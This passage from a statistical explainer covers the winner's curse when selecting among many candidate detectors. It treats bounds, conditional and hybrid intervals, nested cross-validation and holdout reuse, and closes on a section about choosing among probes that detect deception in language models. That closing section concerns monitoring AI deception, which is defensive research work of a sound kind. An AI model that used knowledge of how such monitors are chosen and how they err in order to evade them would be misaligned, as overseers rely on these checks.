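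To test how well each method chose rules, Možina and colleagues measured the true accuracy of the five rules it rated highest. The correction had the best average rank, 3.1, compared with 3.3 for Domingos's formula and 3.5 for the m-estimate with m = 2, but these differences were not statistically significant. The correction led to shorter rules because it penalises long ones more heavily.

The correction can also change which rule is chosen. Suppose the 5-of-5 rule and the 80-of-100 rule both come from a table of 200 examples, half of them positive, and from a search with μ = 3. The 2018 version gives them corrected accuracies of 0.75 and 0.78, so the 80-of-100 rule ranks first. Detectors scored for accuracy on the same test set keep their order after correction, because they have the same coverage and the same distribution of lucky scores.

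A value of μ computed from the full data is too strict in later rounds of a rule search, because fewer examples and fewer possible rules remain. Možina and colleagues considered it impractical to recompute μ after every rule. The correction also accounts only for comparisons among rules of the same length, although they found that adding comparisons between lengths made little difference.

### When every candidate is better than chance

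A more serious problem arises with good detectors, because shuffling only shows how well useless ones can do. The best of 20 useless detectors scores about 0.63 on average on 50 balanced examples, and it exceeds 0.70 in roughly one shuffle in twenty. A winner at 0.90 is therefore better than a coin flip, but shuffling doesn't show whether its true accuracy is 0.90 or 0.80.

The extreme value correction has the same weakness. In the earlier case of 20 independent detectors with a true accuracy of 0.80, the winner averaged about 0.90. A statistic that large is so improbable under random labels that allowing for 20 tries hardly affects it. The correction lowers 0.90 to only about 0.87, which leaves two-thirds of the optimism.

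Možina and colleagues describe a stronger correction that assumes all candidates are equally good. It treats the winner's lead over the common true value as luck, and estimates the size of that luck from the shuffled data. In their example, 1,000 yes/no attributes each match the class with probability 0.70, and the best one matches it on 88 of 100 examples. Solving their equation gives a corrected value of 0.73, although the article's printed figures imply 0.69. The correction is too large if the winner really is better than the rest. Možina and colleagues recommend the general version, which doesn't assume that the candidates are equally good, but acknowledge that luck on shuffled data may differ from luck on the real data.

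### Bounds that hold for every candidate at once

Another approach is to leave the winner's score unchanged and estimate how far it could be from the winner's true accuracy. If we can find a margin t such that the candidates' scores are probably all within t of their true accuracies, then the winner's score is too, however we picked it.

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, provides such a margin. Let X be one candidate's score on n independent examples and θ its true accuracy. For any positive number λ, the chance that X exceeds θ by at least t is at most

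e^(−λnt) × E[e^(λn(X − θ))]

This is Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity can rarely be many times its average. The expectation is a product of n factors, one for each example, and Hoeffding proved that each factor is at most e^(λ²/8). The bound is therefore e^(−λnt + nλ²/8), which is smallest at λ = 4t, where it equals e^(−2nt²).

Doubling this allows for scores that are too low as well as too high. The union bound then extends it to N candidates, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. The probability that any score misses by t or more is at most 2N e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to d and solving for t gives

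t = √(ln(2N/d)/(2n))

For 20 detectors, 50 examples and d = 0.05, t is √(ln(800)/100), or 0.26. If the winner scored 0.90, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its true accuracy is at least 0.64.

The Bonferroni correction also uses the union bound, but it divides the permitted 5 percent error among the candidates and computes an ordinary interval for each, such as the exact Clopper–Pearson interval. With 20 candidates, each interval has at most a 0.25 percent chance of missing that candidate's true accuracy. The table shows the result for a winner that got 45 of 50 examples right.

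| Candidates | Hoeffding and union bound | Bonferroni with exact intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 to 1 | 0.78 to 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.64 to 1 | 0.71 to 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 to 1 | 0.64 to 0.99 |

The exact intervals are narrower because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold even for a true accuracy of 0.5, where scores vary most. Hoeffding's formula is still useful for planning because it shows how the number of examples needed grows with the number of candidates.

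If every score is within t of the candidate's true accuracy, the selection loss is at most 2t. This is because the best candidate's true accuracy is at most t above its score, that score is no higher than the winner's, and the winner's score is at most t above its true accuracy. With 20 detectors and 50 examples, the limit is 0.52, which is too loose to be useful. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.10 would take about 1,340 examples.

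The union bound behind the Bonferroni correction holds under any dependence between the candidates, as Zrnic and Fithian note. Correlation only makes the margin wider than necessary. With 20 candidates and normal errors, the Bonferroni margin is 3.02 standard errors. This is almost exactly what is needed if the candidates are independent, but about 2.65 would be enough if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The 2018 article on extreme value correction dismisses Bonferroni for machine learning partly on the mistaken claim that it assumes independent hypotheses. The article's other objection is that millions of hypotheses would make any finding insignificant.

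The objection about millions of hypotheses is stronger when a rule covers fewer examples. Hoeffding's margin for a million candidates is 0.42 on 50 examples but 0.13 on 500. With ten yes/no attributes, we have to count all 59,048 possible rules, because the ones the program looks at depend on the data. The margin is then 0.27 for a rule that covers 100 examples and more than 1 for a rule that covers 5.

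Ranking by these lower limits would therefore put the 80-of-100 rule far ahead of the 5-of-5 rule. For detectors tested on the same examples, the lower limits give the same ranking as the scores, so the correction changes only the performance figure we report, not which detector we choose.

### Conditional intervals

Bonferroni intervals are designed to cover the true scores of all 20 candidates at once, although we only want to report one. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) develops intervals for the winner alone. These methods correct the winner's reported score but take the rule for picking the winner as given.

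Suppose the candidates' scores have independent normal noise with a known standard error σ. The winner's score x₁ had to beat the runner-up's score x₂, or another candidate would have won. Given x₂, the winner's score comes from the part of its normal distribution that lies above x₂. If the winner's true accuracy is θ, the chance of a score of at least x₁ is

P = Q((x₁ − θ)/σ) / Q((x₂ − θ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The value of θ that makes P equal to 0.5 is a corrected estimate, which is equally likely to be too high or too low. The values that make P equal to 0.025 and 0.975 are the ends of a 95 percent interval.

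Suppose we test 20 detectors on 50 examples, and each score has a standard error of 0.057. The winner scores 0.90 and the runner-up 0.88, a typical gap when all the detectors are equally good. Correcting the winner's score for the number of detectors tried lowers it to 0.80. The correction is no reason to switch to the runner-up, whose 0.88 is uncorrected and probably also too high.

The interval runs from 0.31 to 1.00. It is so wide because a weak detector that happened to beat the runner-up's 0.88 would most likely have beaten it only narrowly, so a score of 0.90 cannot rule out a weak detector. If the runner-up had scored 0.70, the interval would run from 0.79 to 1.01, the same as the uncorrected interval to two decimals.

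As the gap closes, the interval grows without limit, a weakness that *Valuing Winners* (2026) also stresses. Small gaps are common with small test sets. If 20 independent detectors each have a true accuracy of 0.80, at least two tie for first place on 50 examples about 31 percent of the time.

A conditional interval gives a stronger guarantee than an unconditional one. It has its stated coverage whichever candidate wins, while an unconditional interval has it only on average over the possible winners. An unconditional interval could therefore be too narrow whenever one particular detector wins, as long as that detector rarely wins.

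### Hybrid intervals

Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid as the default. It first computes very cautious intervals that cover all the candidates' true values at once, for example with 99.5 percent confidence. It then applies the conditional method but considers only true values inside the winner's cautious interval. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) gives the coverage needed in the conditional step as (1 − α)/(1 − β), where α is the overall error rate and β is the error rate of the cautious intervals. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.005, this is 95.5 percent.

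The table compares the methods for a winner that scored 0.90. It assumes that the errors are independent and normal, and that the other detectors scored at least 0.60. As with any normal interval, the upper limits can exceed 1. The last row shows the zoom correction of Zrnic and Fithian.

| Method | Runner-up at 0.88 | Runner-up at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.79 to 1.01 | 0.79 to 1.01 |
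| Bonferroni | 0.73 to 1.07 | 0.73 to 1.07 |
| Conditional | 0.31 to 1.00 | 0.79 to 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 0.69 to 1.00 | 0.79 to 1.01 |
| Zoom, with union bound | 0.73 to 1.07 | 0.73 to 1.07 |

The hybrid interval is close to the uncorrected one when there is a clear winner, and it stays reasonably narrow when the top scores are close. When they are close, it is narrower than Bonferroni's interval but has a lower lower limit, so Bonferroni is slightly better for someone who mainly wants to know how bad the chosen detector could be.

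The hybrid gives up the conditional guarantee, as *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) points out. In that paper's simulations, the hybrid's intervals were narrower on average in every setting than those from locally simultaneous inference, an earlier method by Zrnic and Fithian that limits a Bonferroni-style correction to the candidates that could plausibly have won.

### Two cases from economics

Andrews and colleagues applied their methods to JOBSTART, a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 US sites. Twelve sites showed small and statistically insignificant effects on earnings. At the thirteenth, in San Jose, participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years. The US Department of Labor then tried the San Jose programme at 12 new sites, where the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135.

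The winner's curse could have contributed to this result. In simulations based on the trial, the winning site's estimate was too high about 85 percent of the time, and conventional 95 percent intervals contained the true effect only about 80 percent of the time. For the actual data, though, the conditional and hybrid intervals were similar to the conventional one, and Andrews and colleagues concluded that the winner's curse alone could not explain the disappointing replication. The programme had also succeeded in a separate trial, which supports their view that something specific to San Jose mattered.

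The competition is closer in their second case. They selected neighbourhoods in each of 50 US commuting zones by how well children from poor families who grew up there did as adults. The table shows the estimated gain in adult income, in percentile points, over the average neighbourhood where families with housing vouchers lived. The gains are averaged over the 50 zones.

| Method | Estimated gain | Width of 95% interval |
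|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 12.25 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.58 |
| Conditional | 8.19 | 21.46 |

Moving to the selected neighbourhoods still appears to help, but the conventional interval greatly understates the uncertainty. In simulations based on the same data, the coverage of shrinkage with a normal prior ranged from 1 percent in some zones to over 80 percent in others, and was worse where the prior fitted badly.

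The correction can also overturn a reported result. In an earlier version of the article, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) reanalysed an experiment on how matching donations affects charitable giving. Their corrected estimates for the best-performing treatment fell below the conventional interval.

### What these intervals assume

Conditional and hybrid intervals require normally distributed scores and a known or estimated covariance matrix, which gives the variance of each score and shows how the errors of each pair are correlated. These intervals can handle correlated candidates, but the correlations can't be estimated from total scores alone, which are usually all a published leaderboard gives. Someone who tests 20 detectors on the same 50 examples can see which examples each one got wrong, but would have to estimate 20 variances and 190 correlations from those 50 examples.

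The normal approximation is also doubtful for small test sets. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) reports simulations with non-normal data in which conditional and hybrid intervals were much narrower than the alternatives but contained the true value too rarely. Their coverage improved as the sample grew. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* extends the hybrid method to a broader family of distributions that includes the binomial. Because the binomial describes counts of correct answers, a version for small tests with independent errors is possible.

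The data determine which rules exist as well as which one wins, and a calculation that treats the rules as a fixed list does not allow for this. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review, gives a close parallel in regression trees, which divide the data into regions and predict an average for each. An ordinary interval for a region's average loses its stated coverage if the same data were used to draw the region's boundaries.

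### The zoom correction

Zrnic and Fithian designed the zoom correction for cases where the errors are not normal or their dependence is unknown. Like Bonferroni, it starts from a region that covers all the candidates at once, but it spends little of the permitted error on candidates that are far behind. In the simplest version, let S(r) be the largest chance that any one score misses its true value by more than r, and let Δⱼ be the gap between the winner's score and candidate j's score. The distance r from the winner's score to the lower limit solves

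Σ S(max{r, (Δⱼ − r)/3}) = α

where the sum includes the winner itself, with a gap of zero. A candidate whose gap is less than 4r contributes S(r), exactly as it would under Bonferroni. A candidate much further back contributes almost nothing. If all the rivals are extremely far behind, only the winner's own term remains, and the interval is the uncorrected one. The upper limit solves a similar equation and tends to be closer to the winner's score, which makes sense because that score is more likely to be too high than too low.

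The zoom correction helps only when the gaps between the winner and its rivals are very large. With 20 candidates and normal errors, r is 3.02 standard errors under Bonferroni, so the lower limit improves only if some rival is more than 12 standard errors behind the winner. On 50 examples that gap is 0.68, so if the winner scored 0.90, a rival would have to score below 0.22. On 10,000 examples the gap is about 0.05, which many rivals could have. For a small test set, the zoom correction therefore usually gives the same lower limit as Bonferroni, which is why both races in the table have the same result.

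In simulations with normal scores, Zrnic and Fithian found that the zoom correction was about as good as the hybrid, and better with very many candidates. Conditional intervals were often very wide. In climate records, conditional intervals were the widest for the warmest and coldest days, but the narrowest for the warmest and coldest places. When the covariance is known, Zrnic and Fithian think the hybrid is usually the most powerful method, and they suggest building it on zoom intervals instead of ordinary simultaneous ones.

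The candidates whose scores are within 2r of the winner's form a set that probably includes the one with the highest true score. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two language models, Zrnic and Fithian's correction gave a set of six models when they ranked by win rate, compared with nine under the ordinary union bound. When they used Bradley–Terry scores, which account for the strength of each opponent, the set had one model instead of two.

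Such a set shows whether the data justify preferring the highest-scoring candidate. For 20 detectors on 50 examples, 2r is 0.34, so if the winner scores 0.90, the set includes every detector that scores above 0.56. Someone could choose among them on other grounds, such as cost or speed. The union bound makes the set larger than necessary here. Detectors tested on the same examples share some of their sampling error, so comparing two of them directly is more precise.

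### Choosing with some randomness

*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) changes how the winner is picked to avoid the very wide intervals that occur when the top scores are close. It uses the exponential mechanism, which picks a candidate at random, with chances that rise exponentially with score. With one setting of the mechanism, detectors that scored 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80 would have chances of 73, 27 and 0.5 percent.

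A small change in the scores then slightly changes each detector's chance of being chosen, instead of replacing one winner with another. Knowing which detector was chosen therefore gives less information about the noise in its score, and more of the data remains available for estimating its accuracy. The method gives intervals with the conditional guarantee and does not require normally distributed data. It uses the data to set the amount of randomness, aiming to keep the quality of the selection high.

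*Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) also studies random selection and compares four kinds of conditional interval for the winner. In its simulations, when the true effects were close to zero, the classical estimator was extremely biased and the randomised estimators had the lowest errors.

Unlike the other methods for reporting a winner's score, random selection sometimes picks a detector that scored lower. This does little harm when the top detectors are nearly tied, which is also when conditional intervals without randomness are widest.

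## Holding data back: validation sets and nested cross-validation

The most direct way to get an unbiased score for the winning candidate is to test it on examples that weren't used to choose it. This works regardless of how many candidates there were or how their errors are related, but it leaves fewer examples for making the choice.

### Training, selection and test sets

Candidates that learn from data, such as probes, need three sets of labelled examples. We fit every candidate on the training set, compare them on the selection set, and score only the winner on the test set. Finished detectors need only the selection and test sets.

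The test score is unbiased because the winner is chosen before the test set is used. The winner is then a single fixed detector, so the standard error and Wilson's interval for a single candidate apply again. When 20 detectors all have a true accuracy of 0.80, the winner averages 0.90 on the 50 examples used to select it but 0.80 on the test set.

A fresh test set does not improve the choice of detector. In the earlier pool of 20 detectors whose true accuracies have a spread of 0.03, choosing on 50 examples gives a selection loss of 0.03, no matter how many examples we then test on.

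### Dividing 150 examples

Suppose we have 150 labelled examples and the same pool of 20 finished detectors, with independent errors. If we choose a winner on 100 examples and test it on the other 50, its expected true accuracy, by the earlier calculation, is 0.834, or 0.022 below the best detector's.

The table gives the same calculation for other splits. The last column shows the width of the 95 percent Wilson interval when the winner scores about 0.83 on the test set.

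| Selection / test examples | Winner's true accuracy | Selection loss | Width of final interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 100 | 0.826 | 0.030 | 0.15 |
| 75 / 75 | 0.831 | 0.026 | 0.17 |
| 100 / 50 | 0.834 | 0.022 | 0.21 |
| 125 / 25 | 0.836 | 0.020 | 0.29 |

Going from a 75/75 split to 100/50 reduces the selection loss by only about 0.003 but makes the interval about a fifth wider. If the detectors' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the loss falls even less, from 0.010 to 0.008. An even split is therefore better here if the score will decide whether anyone uses the detector at all. If someone has to use one of the 20 detectors whatever the score, all 150 examples should go into choosing it, which gives a selection loss of 0.018.

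Splitting is not clearly better than an adjusted interval in this case. If the winner got 132 of the 150 examples right, a Bonferroni interval for 20 candidates would be about 0.17 wide, the same as the interval from 75 fresh examples, and the choice would be slightly better because it would use all 150 examples. But the split gives an unbiased score and doesn't require a count of the candidates, which is useful if nobody recorded the discarded ones. Researchers can use the same kind of split to check a choice among deception probes.

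### Cross-validation

When candidates also need training, a three-way split leaves every set small. Cross-validation avoids this by using every example for both training and testing, but never for both with the same model. With 150 examples split into ten equal parts, called folds, each model trains on nine folds (135 examples) and is tested on the remaining one. We then average the results over all 150 examples.

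This produces ten models, none of which should be kept, according to *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues, 2017). Instead, we train the final model on all 150 examples. The cross-validated score estimates the average accuracy of the models that the learning method produces from 135 examples, not the accuracy of any one model. Because most methods improve with more data, this estimate tends to be slightly too low for a model trained on all 150.

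To choose among several configurations, such as different layers for a probe or different settings of a learning program, we cross-validate each one, keep the best, and retrain it on all the data. Its cross-validated score is biased upward because we picked the highest of many noisy scores. The score is also biased downward because cross-validation trains on fewer examples than the final retraining does. Tsamardinos and colleagues note that we can't know in advance which bias is larger. With many folds and many configurations, the score is usually too high.

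### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation removes this optimism by treating the choice of configuration as part of training. With 150 examples, ten folds and 20 configurations, it works as follows.

1. Set aside one fold of 15 examples.
2. Cross-validate all 20 configurations on the remaining 135 examples, using the other nine folds, and pick the best.
3. Retrain that configuration on all 135 examples and test it on the 15 set aside.
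4. Repeat the first three steps for each of the other folds and average the 150 results.
5. Run the selection once more on all 150 examples to get the final model.

The inner loop in step 2 makes the choice, and the outer loop measures how well such choices perform. None of the 15 outer test examples affects the choice they are used to score. The whole procedure takes more computing time because it trains 2,011 models, compared with 201 for ordinary cross-validation with the same configurations.

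The selected configuration can differ between outer folds. One might be selected in six folds and another in four, and the nested score averages over both. The score therefore estimates the average accuracy of whatever the selection procedure picks using about 135 examples, not the accuracy of the particular model from step 5, which may be better or worse. If the selected configuration often changes between folds, the data do not clearly favour any one configuration.

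Finished detectors need no inner cross-validation. We choose the top scorer on 135 examples, record its results on the other 15, and repeat until every example has been held out once. In the pool of 20 detectors, choosing on 135 examples gives an expected true accuracy of 0.837, compared with 0.838 when choosing on all 150. So we can use all the examples for the final choice and still get a nearly unbiased score for the procedure.

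Attaching an interval to that score is harder. The choices in different folds rely on mostly the same examples, so the 150 results are not independent. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, cite a proof that no unbiased estimate of the variance of k-fold cross-validation exists. The results also depend on how the examples are split into folds. *Estimating misclassification error* recommends repeating cross-validation 10 to 30 times to allow for this, and advises against using cross-validation to estimate the error of one trained classifier. A separate test set avoids both difficulties, if there are enough examples for one.

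*Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* points out that the statistician Mervyn Stone described nested cross-validation in the 1970s, before it had that name, as "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice".

### How large the optimism can be

The best-known measurement of this bias comes from Varma and Simon (2006), *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*. They simulated gene studies with 40 patients, 20 in each of two classes, and 6,000 gene measurements per patient. All the measurements were random noise, so every classifier had a true error rate of 50 percent. They used cross-validation to tune two kinds of classifier on each of at least 1,000 such data sets, then tested the tuned classifiers on 20,000 new samples.

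The first, shrunken centroids, assigns a patient to the class with the more similar average profile and has one setting to tune. Its best cross-validated error averaged 37.8 percent and was below 30 percent on 18.5 percent of the data sets. The second, a support vector machine, looks for a boundary with a wide margin between the classes and has two settings to tune. Its best cross-validated error averaged 41.7 percent. Both were wrong half the time on the new samples.

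Nested cross-validation gave an average error of 54.2 percent for shrunken centroids. Varma and Simon attribute the excess over 50 percent to training on 39 patients instead of 40, but on pure noise the true error is 50 percent for any number of patients. A more likely cause is that they left out one patient at a time, which leaves 19 patients in that patient's class and 20 in the other. The average profile of the smaller class is then slightly noisier, so the classifier is slightly more likely to assign the left-out patient to the wrong class. Tsamardinos and colleagues recommend folds large enough to keep the class proportions roughly the same as in the full data.

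For the support vector machine, the nested method gave an estimated error of 35.3 percent on data in which 10 of the 6,000 genes truly differed between the classes. The true error was 32.0 percent. The smaller training sets are a plausible reason for the gap here.

The optimism was much smaller in Cawley and Talbot's experiments on 13 standard data sets, where there was something to learn and most training sets had several hundred examples. They used kernel ridge regression, which classifies a new example by its similarity to the training examples. They tuned two settings either once on all the data, keeping them fixed during cross-validation, or afresh within each fold. Tuning once gave a lower error on all 13 data sets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points, and the difference was more than twice its standard error on 11 of them.

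A bias of one point is small beside the 12 points for shrunken centroids, but it can still exceed the difference between competing methods, and it favours some methods more than others. Cawley and Talbot examined a widely used shortcut, tuning the settings on the first five of 100 random partitions of the data and reusing their median for all the others. On five of the 13 data sets, this favoured kernel ridge regression significantly more than a rival classifier. When they deliberately made the tuning noisier, most of the harm did not show up in the shortcut's results, which were therefore most over-optimistic for the least reliable tuning.

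### When tuning harms the choice

The same article gives evidence on selection loss by comparing two versions of kernel ridge regression. One measures similarity with a single scale for all attributes, and the other tunes a separate scale for each. The second, more flexible version includes the first as a special case, so with perfect tuning it would never do worse. Yet the simpler version had a significantly lower test error on most of the 13 data sets, and the flexible one was significantly better on only one. On a heart disease data set, the simpler version misclassified 16.7 percent of test cases and the flexible one 22.8 percent, even though the flexible one had scored better on the tuning criterion.

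Tuning many settings resembles oversearching for rules, because more settings give the search more ways to fit chance features of the selection data. Cawley and Talbot tracked tuning in 1,000 simulated data sets of 64 examples each. The cross-validated error fell throughout, but the true error stopped falling after 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

They conclude that low variance matters at least as much as lack of bias in a selection criterion, because overrating every candidate equally doesn't change their order. In another simulation, they compared selection sets of 64 and 256 examples. The larger sets led to settings closer to the best ones and fewer poor results. When more data are unavailable, a similar remedy is to repeat cross-validation with different folds and average the scores, which Tsamardinos and colleagues found led to better choices.

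### Correcting the score without retraining

Nested cross-validation can take too long when each model is slow to train. Two faster methods use the predictions from ordinary cross-validation to estimate how much selection inflates the score. Both correct the reported score without changing which candidate is chosen.

Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009), in *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation*, treat each fold as a small selection problem of its own. Let eₖ(c) be the error rate of configuration c on fold k, let c* be the configuration with the lowest error over all K folds, and let cₖ be the one with the lowest error on fold k alone. The estimated bias is

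(1/K) × Σ [eₖ(c*) − eₖ(cₖ)]

The bracket is the overall winner's error on one fold minus the error of the configuration that does best on that fold. Adding the average of this difference over all folds to the winner's cross-validated error gives the corrected error.

They applied this to gene data from 128 tissue samples, of which 40 were tumours, using half the samples for training and half for testing. The best cross-validated error was 4.7 percent. Adding the estimated bias of 2.7 points gave a corrected error of 7.4 percent, compared with a test error of 8 percent. Over 100 random divisions of the samples, the corrected error averaged 7.3 percent and the test error 7.8 percent.

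The method needs reasonably large folds. In simulations with 40 examples and no signal, the true error was 50 percent. With ten folds of four examples, the correction raised the estimated error of a nearest-neighbour classifier from 43 to 57.7 percent. With five folds of eight, the corrected estimate was 52.4 percent.

Tsamardinos and colleagues explain why. If there are many configurations and small folds, some configuration usually gets everything in a fold right, so eₖ(cₖ) is zero. The estimated bias then equals the winner's error, and the correction doubles that error. For example, 20 equally good detectors might be tested on 50 examples in ten folds of five. If their true accuracy is 0.80, the winner's measured error is about 0.10, and doubling it happens to give the right answer. If their true accuracy is 0.60, the winner's measured accuracy is about 0.73, and the correction lowers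 this to 0.50.

The bootstrap method that Tsamardinos and colleagues propose avoids small folds. It starts with a table of cross-validation predictions, with a row for each example and a column for each configuration. In each round, we draw as many rows as the table has, with replacement, so some rows appear several times and about 37 percent are left out. We pick the configuration that does best on the rows drawn and score it on the rows left out. The corrected score is the average over several hundred rounds, and the range of the middle 95 percent of the rounds' scores serves as an interval.

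With 20 finished detectors and 50 examples, each round chooses a detector on about 32 distinct examples and scores it on the other 18. Those 18 had no influence on the choice, so the selection doesn't inflate the score. But a choice based on 32 examples tends to be slightly worse than one based on 50, which makes the corrected score a little too low when the detectors differ in quality.

Tsamardinos and colleagues found the same in simulations, using 98,000 tables of predictions with 20 to 1,000 examples and 50 to 2,000 configurations. The winner's uncorrected score was up to 0.17 too high. Nested cross-validation was almost unbiased, and the bootstrap method gave scores 0.013 lower on average, with the largest gap, 0.034, at 20 examples. On samples from nine real data sets, with 610 configurations and AUROC as the measure, both methods had low bias, and the bootstrap intervals were accurate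 or somewhat too wide. Using AUROC with the bootstrap method requires some care, because the method pools suspicion scores from models trained on different folds, and those scores must be on the same scale.

Tsamardinos and colleagues also tried to save time by dropping configurations that fell behind in the first few folds. This worked well with 500 examples. With 100 or fewer, it often discarded more than 95 percent of the configurations after the first couple of folds, when each had made only a few predictions, and this reduced the final model's performance by up to 9 percent. They recommend waiting for at least 50 predictions before dropping any configurations.

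Iyengar and colleagues calculate the bias with a formula instead of resampling. In a portfolio problem with 40 assets and 100 observations, the uncorrected estimate was too optimistic and five-fold cross-validation was too pessimistic, while their corrected estimate tracked the true objective closely enough to identify the best setting. The formula requires a mathematical description of how the data determine the decision, which is often unavailable for a detector built by trial and error.

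### Passing over the top scorer

Some selection rules try to improve the choice by not always taking the highest-scoring candidate. The one-standard-error rule, from the 1984 book *Classification and Regression Trees* by Leo Breiman and colleagues, picks the simplest candidate whose cross-validated error is within one standard error of the lowest. If the top detector gets 45 of 50 examples right, its standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/50), or 0.042, so the rule picks the simplest detector that gets at least 43 right.

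The one-standard-error rule helps if simpler candidates tend to do at least as well on new data as their scores suggest, as they did in Cawley and Talbot's comparison. It requires ranking the candidates by simplicity, which is possible for rules with different numbers of conditions but not for probes on different layers of a model. One standard error is also an arbitrary margin, because it ignores how often two detectors disagree on the same test. A gap of 45 to 43 is stronger evidence if the detectors disagree on only two examples than if they disagree on twelve. The rule also doesn't remove optimism from the reported score, because it still picks from the detectors that did best on the selection set.

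Andrew Ng showed in *Preventing "Overfitting" of Cross-Validation Data* (1997) that when the selection data are noisy and there are many candidates, it can be better to choose a candidate that doesn't have the lowest error. The earlier result that the top scorer on a shared test is always the best bet doesn't apply here, because it assumes that each candidate's errors are unrelated to the others', and a wrong label affects every candidate at once.

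Suppose 5 of 50 selection examples have the wrong label. A detector that is right about every example then scores 45. A detector can only score higher by matching at least one wrong label, which means getting that example wrong. We may never see such a score among a handful of candidates, but among thousands, some will reach 47 or 48 by matching wrong labels, and they will rank above the perfect detector.

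Ng's method uses the data to choose how far down the ranking to go. It leaves out one selection example at a time, ranks the candidates on the rest, and records how the candidate at each rank does on the example left out. It then uses the rank with the best record. This consistently beat taking the top scorer in his experiments, which covered only one type of problem. With 50 examples, the records of neighbouring ranks would differ mostly by chance, so correcting doubtful labels is probably a better use of time.

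### Using one test set many times

A test set stays independent of the selection process only until someone acts on its results. If the chosen detector scores poorly on the test set and we go back to try another, the test set has become part of the selection set.

In *The Reusable Holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues simulated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 attributes and a random label. An analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and combined 500 of them in a classifier. Each correlation was tiny, but together they raised the measured accuracy on the held-out data to about 63 percent, when the true accuracy was 50 percent.

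Their remedy puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. When the analyst asks for a score, the program compares the training score with the held-out score. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns almost nothing new about the held-out examples. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. In the simulation, this kept the reported accuracy near 50 percent.

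The method suits large data sets. On 50 examples, the score of a detector with a true accuracy of 0.80 has a standard error of 0.057, so chance differences would often exceed a threshold much below 0.11. With a threshold that high, the program would miss much of the optimism we want to detect.

Evidence from practice is more reassuring about large benchmarks. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models ranked almost the same, and gains on the old test sets came with larger gains on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that reuse was not the main cause of the drop.

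In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues studied more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants could check their progress repeatedly on one held-out set, while a second set, used only once, determined the final ranking. The researchers compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

These findings don't carry over to a test set of 50 examples. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000. If 1,000 detectors all had a true accuracy of 0.80 and made independent errors, the best score would be about 0.013 too high on average with 10,000 examples, and about 0.16 too high with 50. A small test set can also rank detectors wrongly the first time it is used. If their errors are independent, a detector with a true accuracy of 0.83 beats one with 0.80 almost every time on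 10,000 examples, but only about 65 percent of the time on 50.

### Errors shared by both halves

Splitting the data removes the effects of chance in the selection data, but not an error present in both halves. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) study this problem in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, for rules used to decide how to treat people, such as which city a refugee should move to. Nobody observes how a refugee would have fared in another city, so researchers often predict it with a statistical model. They use the predictions both to find the best assignment and to estimate how much it would help. A common safeguard is to train one model for choosing and another, on separate data, for evaluating.

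Their simplest example shows why this can fail. A treatment's dose ranges from 0 to 1, and its benefit rises steadily to a maximum of 1 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to zero at a dose of 1. A researcher has unlimited data on random doses and fits a straight line through the origin to half of it. The line has a slope of 0.995 and a typical error of only 0.06. It predicts that the best dose is 1, with a benefit of 0.995, but the true benefit of that dose is zero. A line fitted to the other half of the data would be identical and would appear to confirm the predicted benefit.

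Bastani and colleagues also simulated refugee placement so that no assignment could beat a random one. Evaluating assignments with a model still showed employment gains of around 60 percent, similar to the 22 to 75 percent in published work. They also reviewed 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science*. Of these, 53 used a model to evaluate their decisions, and only four of those trained the evaluation model on separate data.

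A detector's accuracy on correctly labelled test examples doesn't have this problem, because we can see whether each answer is right. Bastani and colleagues make the same distinction. The problem returns if a model supplies the labels. Suppose an automatic grader wrongly labels all evasive answers safe, and 10 percent of the examples are evasive. A detector that makes the same mistake and no others has a true accuracy of 0.90 but scores 1.00 on both the selection set and the test set. A perfect detector scores about 0.90 on both. We would therefore choose the worse detector, and the test set would appear to confirm that it is perfect. More examples would make this outcome more certain. In this case, a person could find the fault by checking the labels of the examples on which the two detectors disagree, about 15 out of 150.

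## Choosing among detectors of unsafe AI behaviour

Researchers who want to detect deception in a language model rarely train just one probe. Each design decision has several reasonable settings, and every combination gives another candidate probe. Labelled examples of real deception are much harder to produce than probes.

### How one probe becomes thousands of candidates

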